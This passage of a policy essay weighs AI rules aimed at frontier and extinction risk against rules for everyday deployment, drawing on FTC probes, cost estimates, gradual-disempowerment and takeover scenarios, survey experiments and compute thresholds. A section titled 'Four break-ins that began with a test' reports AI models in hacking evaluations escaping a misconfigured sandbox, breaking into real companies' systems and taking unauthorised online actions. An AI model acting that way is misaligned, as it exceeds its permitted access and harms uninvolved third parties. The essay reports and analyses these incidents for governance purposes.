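Courts make wrongdoers pay for the harm they cause, and the prospect of paying encourages care beforehand. Liability can do neither for extinction, because no claimant or court would be left. It also works poorly for smaller catastrophes. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can't pay most of it, so liability gives the company no financial reason to avoid the damage beyond its means. These risks therefore need rules that apply before any harm occurs. This premise gives the best reason of the four to treat the gravest risks specially, and it doesn't depend on a precise estimate of how likely they are.

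This argument is weaker as a reason to leave everything else to the courts. Suppose a benefits office wrongly holds back an advance for three weeks, and the claimant borrows at a ruinous rate to buy food. She could sue, but the case would cost more than the advance was worth, and a payment next year wouldn't help her buy food now. Money also can't undo a death caused by a hospital program's dosing error.

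A defender of the premise can point out that the law leaves many irreparable harms to later remedies. Most fatal car crashes lead to insurance claims and sometimes prosecutions, and survivors can change the road or the car. A society can learn from the first hundred mistakes of a hospital program, but not from its own extinction. That difference is real, but governments still require new medicines to be approved in advance, because a bad medicine can kill many people before anyone sees the pattern and because patients can't judge the risk for themselves. Some hospital software resembles a medicine in both respects. The premise therefore separates extinction very well from a bad film recommendation, but less clearly from a program that sets doses.

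From the other side, Reason objects that the superintelligence bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection can't be decisive against a rule meant to prevent extinction, because a government that waited for the harm would act too late. But advance bans also have drawbacks, and Barnett and Scher list slower benefits from AI among those of a Halt. Even if Congress later repealed a ban, patients might already have died waiting for a treatment that AI would have found sooner. Since irreversible losses are possible with or without a ban, a pause that lawmakers must regularly renew seems easier to defend than a permanent ban, and Marcus's position is close to this.

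### Existing law and the FTC's investigation

The premise about existing law is that a government needs no new statute to deal with everyday AI. The best recent test of this premise is an investigation that the FTC began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency is relying on the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices whatever tools a company uses.

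On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi reports that they demand documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

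A general consumer law can force some of the richest AI companies to hand over internal records. This supports the premise, though an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. The first news reports did not identify the conduct being investigated, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

The FTC's inquiry, however, poses a problem for the narrow view as a whole. It concerns safety incidents at frontier companies, which are much closer to the gravest risks than to a shop's choice of chatbot. If general law can handle those incidents, the case for special frontier rules is weaker. If it can't, supporters of the narrow view need to explain why they trust it to govern AI in hiring and benefits.

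The administration evidently thought that general law was not enough, because it added the duty to report incidents. The timing suggests it did so because an agency can't investigate incidents it doesn't know about. The investigation came amid scrutiny of "previously undisclosed AI security incidents", according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026).

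The legal tests also fit some harms badly. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must generally show that it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network during a test, the victim may not be a consumer of the AI product. Deception usually requires a misleading statement or omission, so a company that promises less about safety runs less legal risk.

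### When nobody discloses the system

Existing law has more trouble with a harm whose cause the victim can't see. An employer might reject an applicant because a program ranked her 300th out of 400, and never mention the program to her. She may have a good claim under discrimination law, but to bring it she has to suspect that software was involved, find out which program, and show that it ranked people like her lower without a good reason. The employer has the rankings, and the vendor knows how the program produced them.

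An American court can order both to hand over documents, but usually only after a rejected applicant has set out a plausible case, which requires some of the facts in those documents. In most cases she must also file a charge with the federal employment agency within 180 or 300 days, depending on where she lives, and that time could easily pass before she learns that a program had ranked her. The FTC could use its legal powers to send 50 pages of demands to companies whose incidents were already in the news, but she has no such powers and no news reports to start from.

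Supporters of the narrow view can fairly say that secrecy in hiring is older than AI. Employers never announced that a manager was biased, and lawyers exposed such managers by comparing results across many applicants. A program used on every applicant may even leave better records than a hundred managers do. But someone outside the company still has to know that the records exist. Requiring employers to tell applicants when software ranks them would solve this, but that would be an AI-specific rule about everyday use. Lawmakers could instead require employers to give reasons for every rejection, whether or not they use software, but that would burden many more employers. Existing law would be adequate for this applicant only if lawmakers first added one of these duties.

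### Who pays for compliance

Everyday rules plausibly cost small deployers more, relative to their size, than frontier rules cost the leading developers. A dentist with six staff can't employ a compliance department the way a company that spends billions on computing can. Forecasts of these costs are much easier to find than measurements.

The best-known forecasts of compliance costs are for the EU's AI Act and date from 2021, when it was still a proposal. The European Commission, which had drafted it, expected the supplier of an average high-risk system, priced at about €170,000, to spend €6,000 to €7,000 meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or roughly 5% to 9% of the price in total. It expected the organisation using the system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, said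 the cost to a small or medium-sized business could reach €400,000. Much of the difference comes from the higher figure's assumption that the business must build a quality-management system from scratch. A maker of medical devices, for example, would already have one.

Both estimates came from parties to a political argument, and neither is a record of what a firm actually paid. The EU has since delayed the high-risk rules, and Colorado repealed its broad AI law after a court blocked enforcement, so firms in both places have few actual compliance costs to report yet.

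Lawmakers can also reduce the burden on small deployers by exempting trivial uses and by requiring the vendor to document a system once, instead of requiring each customer to do it. Critics reply that exemptions impose a burden too, because every firm must work out whether it qualifies, and a cautious owner will pay a lawyer before any duty applies. Vague exemptions do have this problem, but it is much smaller when the law names the uses it covers, such as hiring or lending.

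The other half of the premise, that frontier rules bind only a few rich firms, depends on the rules. Knapp describes California's frontier law as a set of duties to publish safety information, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The burden of those duties falls mainly on the developers. A pause on advanced AI would also affect every customer waiting for a better model, and the ban on precursor traits might take away models that customers already use. Sanders and Casar's summary gives no estimate of either effect. A supporter of their bill may think these effects are justified, but can't also argue that frontier rules don't affect ordinary businesses.

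### Two invented rules

Even if all four premises are roughly right, it doesn't follow that preventing a catastrophe should always come before preventing ordinary harm. An invented example shows what the choice depends on.

The numbers in this example are invented. Over the next five years, there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, and rule X would cut that chance to 0.9%. Errors in the everyday use of AI kill 2,000 people a year, and rule Y would prevent 30% of those deaths.

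The rules can be compared by multiplying each number of deaths by its probability. Rule X lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, and 0.1% of 10 million is 10,000 expected deaths averted. Rule Y averts 600 deaths a year, or 3,000 over the five years, so rule X averts more than three times as many. But if the catastrophe had only a 0.1% chance to begin with, and rule X still removed a tenth of it, leaving 0.09%, rule X would avert 1,000 expected deaths, a third as many as rule Y.

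| Starting chance of catastrophe | Chance under rule X | Expected deaths rule X averts | Deaths rule Y averts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.27% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The size of the catastrophe is the same in every row, so the ranking has to depend on how much harm each rule removes. For rule X, that is the starting chance of catastrophe, times the proportion by which the rule cuts it, times the number of deaths. People disagree widely about the starting chance. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave far higher figures than tournament forecasters did, partly because the experts' threshold for catastrophe was much lower.

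The proportion of the risk that a rule removes matters as much as the starting chance, though people argue about it less. If the starting chance is 1% but rule X removes only a fortieth of it instead of a tenth, rule X averts 2,500 expected deaths and rule Y again averts more. Officials could check rule Y after a year or two by counting deaths, but they could never check rule X that way, because if no catastrophe happened, they couldn't tell whether the rule had prevented one. They would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of models and reports of near misses.

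Prevention-first supporters would object that 10 million deaths is too small a number. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. If its chance were only 0.01% and a rule removed a tenth of that, the rule would avert 80,000 expected deaths, far more than rule Y, even without counting people who would have been born later. The arithmetic is correct, and it explains why low probabilities don't reassure people who hold this view. But the result depends heavily on the share of the risk that the rule removes, which nobody has measured and which could be negative. If an American ban moved frontier research to a less careful country, it could increase the chance of extinction. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but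 the domestic pause would not wait for one.

### When the two rules compete

A government that can adopt both rules doesn't need to rank them. In the first row of the table, the two together avert 13,000 expected deaths. The ranking matters only if the rules compete for a scarce resource, such as the same engineers or time on the legislative calendar. The useful comparison is then deaths averted per engineer or per week of debate, and a modest rule that needs little of either can rank above a more ambitious one.

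Politicians may also trade one rule for another. Knapp writes that the White House has reportedly discussed combining a federal override of state AI laws (preemption) with other priorities. Suppose Congress could pass rule X only by cancelling state laws that did the work of rule Y. With a 1% starting chance, the bargain would avert 7,000 more expected deaths than keeping only the state laws. With a 0.1% chance, it would avert 2,000 fewer. Whether anyone has to make that choice depends on the wording of the bill. As Jung describes it, the draft Great American AI Act would for three years override state rules on developing models but leave state rules on using them in force, so its supporters would not be giving up rule Y to get rule X.

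## The case for extending governance to everyday deployment

Supporters of the broad view think AI-specific rules should cover hospitals and hiring departments as well as frontier laboratories. They have at least four arguments, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others. It matters which ones are sound because they support different rules.

### Harm depends on use

A hospital might ask a language model to summarise the minutes of staff meetings. If the summary leaves something out, somebody will probably notice and ask a colleague. The hospital might also use the same model to summarise medical records when patients are discharged, and a summary that omits a penicillin allergy could kill someone. The model is the same in both cases, but the hospital chooses the task, what information the model receives, and whether a doctor checks the result.

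Proponents generalise from cases like this. They argue that governance should cover deployment as well as models, because how much harm a system does depends heavily on its setting, and rules that apply only to models don't cover deployers' choice of setting.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer a broader theory that fits this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are: it may transform society, but it is a tool that people can and should control. They distinguish inventing new methods, such as large language models, from developing products and from deciding to adopt them. Better methods affect society only after companies have turned them into products and other organisations have adopted those products. They expect this process to take decades. For catastrophic risks, they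 favour resilience over drastic intervention. They argue that if AI is normal, policies designed to control a superintelligence would make matters much worse, for example by increasing inequality.

The argument from use doesn't depend on all of this. The hospital's choice would matter just as much if AI spread in five years instead of fifty, and someone who expects superintelligence soon can still worry about the use of AI in discharge summaries.

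A use can also become dangerous without anyone changing the software. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, points out that a model that poses little risk in isolation may have high-risk results once an organisation builds it into a longer chain of decisions. For instance, a program that sorts letters by urgency does little harm until an office starts closing the cases at the bottom of the pile. Paz also warns regulators that if the law sorts systems into risk categories, companies have a reason to split or relabel their products to stay in a lower one, and the harm may move to places that get less scrutiny. The argument supports rules about use, but a fixed list of dangerous uses would probably become outdated.

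The main difficulty is that some dangers arise before any customer uses a model. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, it is dangerous as soon as a thief copies it, and the thief won't follow rules written for deployers. A model can also cause damage while its developer is testing it. And when ten thousand organisations use the same flawed model, it takes less work for the developer to fix the flaw once than for every organisation to work around it.

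These points refute the claim that harm depends only on use, but the argument still holds if use matters a great deal for many harms. For example, a hospital ward's managers can know that it sends out discharge summaries unchecked on Sundays, which no developer can know, and they could change the rota. The argument is therefore strongest where the deployer has the relevant facts and would generally obey a rule. It is of little help against theft, sabotage or a model's behaviour in the laboratory.

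### Small decisions that add up

Some supporters of the broad view worry less about any single deployment than about the sum of them. Thousands of managers could each introduce AI for sensible reasons and together produce a result that none of them wanted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the most detailed case for this, in six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people's wishes fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
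2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. If they come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
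5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A company with economic power can use it to influence laws, which may bring it more economic power.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. People mostly make things for other people, who can pay because they work too. If companies replaced most workers with AI, people would lose their importance as workers and much of their spending power. Kulveit and colleagues compare the political effects to those in states that depend on oil revenue. A government that doesn't need its citizens'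 taxes has less reason to listen to them, and the same might be true of a government that depended on taxes from AI companies.

In this account, companies hand over more decisions to AI because those that insist on close human oversight are slower and lose business. Employers and young people see automation coming and invest less in human skills, so the next round of automation looks more necessary. Most of these are everyday deployment decisions, and the process doesn't require anyone to plan a takeover or any AI system to rebel.

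*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different way for small harms to accumulate. "Decisive" risk involves one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that ends or cripples civilisation. Under "accumulative" risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fabricated media have ruined public debate, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust each other drift into war.

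Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a visible breakdown. In the milder version of gradual disempowerment, the economy grows and people may live comfortably while their influence shrinks, so it could be hard to persuade anyone that something is wrong.

Both accounts are scenarios without estimates of how likely they are. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from past collapses of civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but her hypothesis also requires a shock from which the world can't recover, and most economies did recover from COVID-19. She calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis further, which seems right because so much depends on how strongly one failure is linked to the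 next.

### Would people simply let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026) criticizes both scenarios for leaving out most of what people do when technology threatens them. He argues that they treat technology as the force that drives history and society as passive. The feedback loops in both scenarios only make the danger worse, and he finds none in which people see what is happening, get angry and slow it down.

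History has many such loops. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička expects larger conflicts, perhaps between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people who have lost work or independence because of it. He also doubts that AI will spread the same way everywhere. The European Union has strong labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures, so a "global and permanent" loss of human influence would have to happen by several routes at once.

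The criticism is good, though a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest and think a state with AI-run police and surveillance could suppress it. They also think people can still intervene. Jedlička's own examples are mixed, since he concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect.

Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that strikes and revolts have often worked because employers needed workers and governments needed soldiers and taxpayers, and they argue that AI would remove this leverage. If they are right, past resistance is a poor guide to later resistance. Resistance could still change the outcome if it comes while employers need most of their staff, and Jedlička's evidence makes such early resistance quite likely. He does not offer this as reassurance, however, because years of violent conflict would be harmful even if they prevented slow disempowerment.

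### Competition and rules on single deployments

Even if gradual disempowerment is a real danger, rules on individual deployments might not help, because competition pushes companies towards the same choices whatever their managers prefer.

An invented example shows how competition can discourage human oversight. Two haulage companies each charge £100 for a delivery that costs them £96, including £3 for dispatchers who approve the routes that software proposes. The first company dismisses its dispatchers and cuts its price to £98. Its costs fall to £93, so it makes £5 instead of £4. If the second company keeps its dispatchers, it can either match the price, which halves its profit to £2, or keep its old price and lose customers. Even if its managers sincerely believe in human oversight, they may give it up within a year.

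A law that required a person to approve every route would relieve the pressure on the second company, because its rival would have to pay for dispatchers too. But the company would face the same pressure again if a foreign haulier not bound by the law could take the same business without dispatchers. Kulveit and colleagues list rules on human oversight among their remedies, but they expect limits on AI's influence to "serve mostly as stopgaps", since the more money a limit costs, the more reason companies have to get around it. Countries that accept such limits may also lose ground to countries that don't.

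A further problem, which even an international treaty wouldn't solve, is that reviewing programs one at a time can miss a decline in people's influence over the economy. An official who examines the routing software will ask whether it is safe, accurate and fair to the drivers. The software may pass, as may ten thousand other programs, and people's influence could still decline.

Measures that apply to the whole economy fit the problem better. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also suggest taxing AI revenue progressively to support human participation. Governments would need information about everyday deployment to do any of this, so the accumulation argument gives them a good reason to collect it, but a much weaker reason to approve each system separately.

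### Four break-ins that began with a test

Another argument for the broad view is that serious events can start with routine choices. A rule that applies only to choices people already recognise as dangerous will miss the routine ones. Four incidents at Anthropic in 2026 are probably the best evidence for this so far.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and on 30 July published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

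The models were doing exercises that required them to break into practice systems. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's partner in the tests was an outside company, Irregular, and that the incidents dated back to April. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment had been set up wrongly and was connected to the internet. TechSpot mentions a misunderstanding behind the arrangement. Anthropic had deliberately left out the safeguards against hacking that come with its public models, which is normal for such tests.

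One model got into a live database. Another published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Muncaster (2026) reported a fourth case on 10 September in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

The models' behaviour contributed to the incidents, as did the wrong connection. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks. A separate case suggests that the models' behaviour matters even without a mistake in the set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*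 (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorised actions online.

Still, a properly sealed environment would have prevented the four break-ins, however recklessly the models behaved. The people who set up the tests had to decide which partner to use, which systems to connect, what to tell the model, and who would check the setup. Offices make similar choices every week, but in this case the choices exposed organisations that had no part in the tests.

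The damage was limited, and the incidents were rare. TechSpot reports that the first three involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor guide to future risk, because it depends on how many of the runs had a faulty connection, and a more capable model could do much more in a single run. The incidents show how a routine mistake can lead to a break-in, but not how likely such a mistake is to lead to a catastrophe.

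A supporter of the narrow view could accept all of this without changing their mind. All four incidents happened in a frontier company's tests, with safeguards switched off, before any customer was involved. They are a reason to supervise frontier developers more closely, including how they connect their test machines, but no reason to supervise a dentist's booking software. The incidents therefore support extending rules to more stages of a system's life, but not to more organisations.

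I find this reply mostly convincing, but it draws the line in slightly the wrong place. A hospital IT department that connects an AI agent to its suppliers' networks makes the same kind of choice as the people who set up the tests, and a similar mistake could harm similar bystanders. The safeguards in the public version of the model lower the risk but don't remove it. Both cases involve a capable agent with access to other people's systems. A rule based on that feature, regardless of who runs the agent, would cover Anthropic, Irregular and the hospital, but not the dentist or the British benefits department's fraud classifier, which only produces a score.

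### Reasons and redress

The arguments so far all depend on harm, whether to a patient, a society or a stranger's database. The last one doesn't. It starts from what an organisation owes to a person when it uses its power over her, and it has three premises:

1. An organisation that makes a consequential decision about someone, such as one about a job, loan, benefit or treatment, owes her reasons that she can challenge and a way to put mistakes right.
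2. It owes her this however small the total harm from its mistakes may be.
3. When software makes or shapes the decision, the organisation can give reasons and correct mistakes only if it prepared for this before it began using the software.

It follows that rules should cover those preparations, which are part of everyday deployment.

The second premise is separate from any claim about harm. Suppose two benefits offices each use a program that wrongly flags one honest applicant in a hundred, and each delays those applicants' money by ten days. The first office tells a flagged applicant that her bank details matched an account in an earlier fraud case, and she can show that the account belongs to her former landlord. The second office tells her only that it is making further checks. Both offices make the same number of errors and cause the same delays, so a calculation like the one comparing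 rules X and Y would rank them equally. Yet most people would say that the second office treats its applicants worse, because they can neither understand nor answer its decision about them.

Kasirzadeh includes this kind of treatment in her scenario for 2040, in which AI systems subject people to discriminatory profiling and unwarranted scrutiny, often without transparency or accountability. She sees it as one of the pressures that could build towards a catastrophe. According to the argument from reasons and redress, it would be wrong even if society never came close to collapse.

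The obvious objection is that this argument is not specific to AI. A clerk who refuses a claim without explanation wrongs the claimant just as much as a program does, and perhaps more, since the clerk could have explained. People are also good at inventing respectable reasons for decisions they made on a hunch. If everyone deserves reasons, the natural remedy is a general law requiring every decision-maker to give them, and supporters of the narrow view can accept that.

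This is a strong objection to the first two premises as grounds for AI-specific law, but it doesn't defeat the third. A manager can ask a clerk a week later why he refused a claim, and overrule him if the answer is poor. An office can review a program's score in a useful way only if it kept the data that went into the score, recorded which version of the program produced it, and has someone on staff who understands both. These arrangements have to be in place before an applicant complains. A general duty to give reasons would need specific rules about records and staffing to work for software, much as a general duty to keep food safe needs specific rules about refrigerators.

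An office that explains exactly what triggered a fraud flag also teaches criminals how to avoid it. It could reasonably withhold some details from the applicant and show them to an independent reviewer instead. Whether human review and appeals correct mistakes depends on staffing and authority.

The argument applies only to consequential decisions, judged by their effect on the person who receives them. Wrongly refusing someone a benefit is consequential even if it happens to only one person a year, but nobody is entitled to a hearing about a film recommendation. This argument is the strongest support for the broad view, because no forecast about superintelligence, however alarming, changes what a benefits office owes a person it has wrongly refused.

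### The claim that talk of extinction distracts

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* complained about talk of AI doomsday, and many people who want rules for present uses of AI agree. *Big bang, low bar*, a later article on how the public discusses risk, disputed the editorial's complaint.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

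They find the causal claims especially weak. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that growth more simply than warnings of doom do. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but so were executives in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down. Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 because its pictures were biased and inaccurate, a present-day problem, which counts against the claim that companies steer discussion towards the future.

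Their main legislative example is California in 2024, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. Against the second premise, they argue that attention isn't fixed and that concern about extinction may increase interest in other risks. They accept that there are some trade-offs, such as whether to spend effort on removing bias from training data, but conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

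That conclusion seems right about the evidence for distraction, but their evidence against distraction is weaker than their confident verdict suggests. Biden's order is no longer in force and California has since passed a frontier law, so the legislative examples are out of date. More importantly, a list of bills on present harms can't show how many more there would have been without the debate about extinction. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, though that doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

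### What the survey experiments measured

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

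Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are, and how much impact they would have.

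The headlines about existential risk did make people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The results for those ratings were as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
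|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-value because they tested many hypotheses.

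Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study didn't replicate this. Its figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so they are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Across all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

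This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, since participants read the headlines and gave their ratings in the same survey. Participants also didn't have to prioritize. They could rate their concern about extinction and biased hiring software nine out of ten each, whereas a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which to discuss.

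Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not legislators' time, research funding or regulators' priorities, where scarce capacity makes a trade-off more plausible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, likewise treats their experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves the question about institutions open. Answering it would require comparing hearings, bills and staff hours before and after warnings of extinction became prominent, and separating the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which arrived at about the same time.

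Talk of extinction also seems to have less hold on the public than its critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on it have not mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as disruption to jobs and damage to mental health. If so, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to take present harms seriously.

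A proven distraction effect would give campaigners a reason to choose their words differently, but it wouldn't settle how far governance should extend. Whether a benefits office should keep records of its fraud scores, for example, depends on how useful those records are, not on how newspapers cover superintelligence.

### Governing both

Several researchers refuse to choose between present and existential risks. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that the public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Others go further and argue that the two kinds of risk are connected.

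Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made an early version of this case in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). They argue that AI already in use can make other existential risks worse, even if nobody builds a superintelligence that escapes control. For example, if false information weakened trust between governments, they might handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their paper a first step and ask for estimates of how strong such links are. Without such estimates, it is hard to say whether reducing a present harm would meaningfully lower existential risk.

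Kasirzadeh proposes different institutions for decisive and accumulative risks. For decisive risks, she wants central oversight of advanced AI development, with international monitoring and emergency procedures, somewhat like the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. Governments would run both systems at once and build on the regulators they already have.

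Sector regulators and a central body could help each other. Suppose an AI agent in one hospital gets into a supplier's records. The health regulator would probably treat it as a local mistake. If energy and transport regulators had reported similar cases involving the same model, a central body could see that the fault lay with the model and raise it with the developer, which no hospital inspector could do alone. A central body that found a weakness in a model could also warn the sectors that rely on it.

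Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need ways to tell when accumulating disruptions become dangerous. Until researchers develop these, the proposed sector bodies won't know when to raise the alarm. The two levels would also compete for some of the same scarce engineers.

A subtler problem is that people can come to take present harms seriously only because of their connection to extinction. Kasirzadeh herself notes that not all social risks have existential implications. The wrongly flagged benefits applicant would be right to object if a regulator ranked her complaint near the bottom because it contributed little to civilisational collapse.

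## Four ways for a law to draw the boundary

Legislators who know which harms a law should prevent still have to write a test that a company's lawyer can apply. A law's trigger is the fact that brings a person or a system under it. AI laws mostly use four triggers: the amount of computation that went into a model, the size of the company that built it, the field in which people use a system, and the effect of a system's output on a decision about someone. Many laws use more than one.

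### The model

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, which all three define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the three laws share one template.

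The California, New York and Illinois laws deal with catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. That threshold is far below the million deaths in Saeri and colleagues' expert survey. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the duties these laws impose. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and the other two states up to $3 million for later violations.

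As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, just over the threshold. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

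The U.S. House of Representatives' draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), uses the same threshold and adds the operations used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to those of the original run. A developer that used 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the first run and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning would have a frontier model, although neither stage reaches the threshold alone.

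The main advantage of this trigger is that the law can apply before anyone has used or stolen the model, because a developer knows roughly how much computation a run will take before it begins. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model with the same abilities as one that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the law would no longer cover it. Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem, because more unremarkable models cross the threshold. Lawmakers can revise the threshold, and SB 53 provides for reviews of its definitions, but the revisions have to continue as methods and chips change.

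The trigger also doesn't depend on how a model is used. A fraud classifier like the British benefits department's takes a tiny fraction of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, however many people it affects.

### The company

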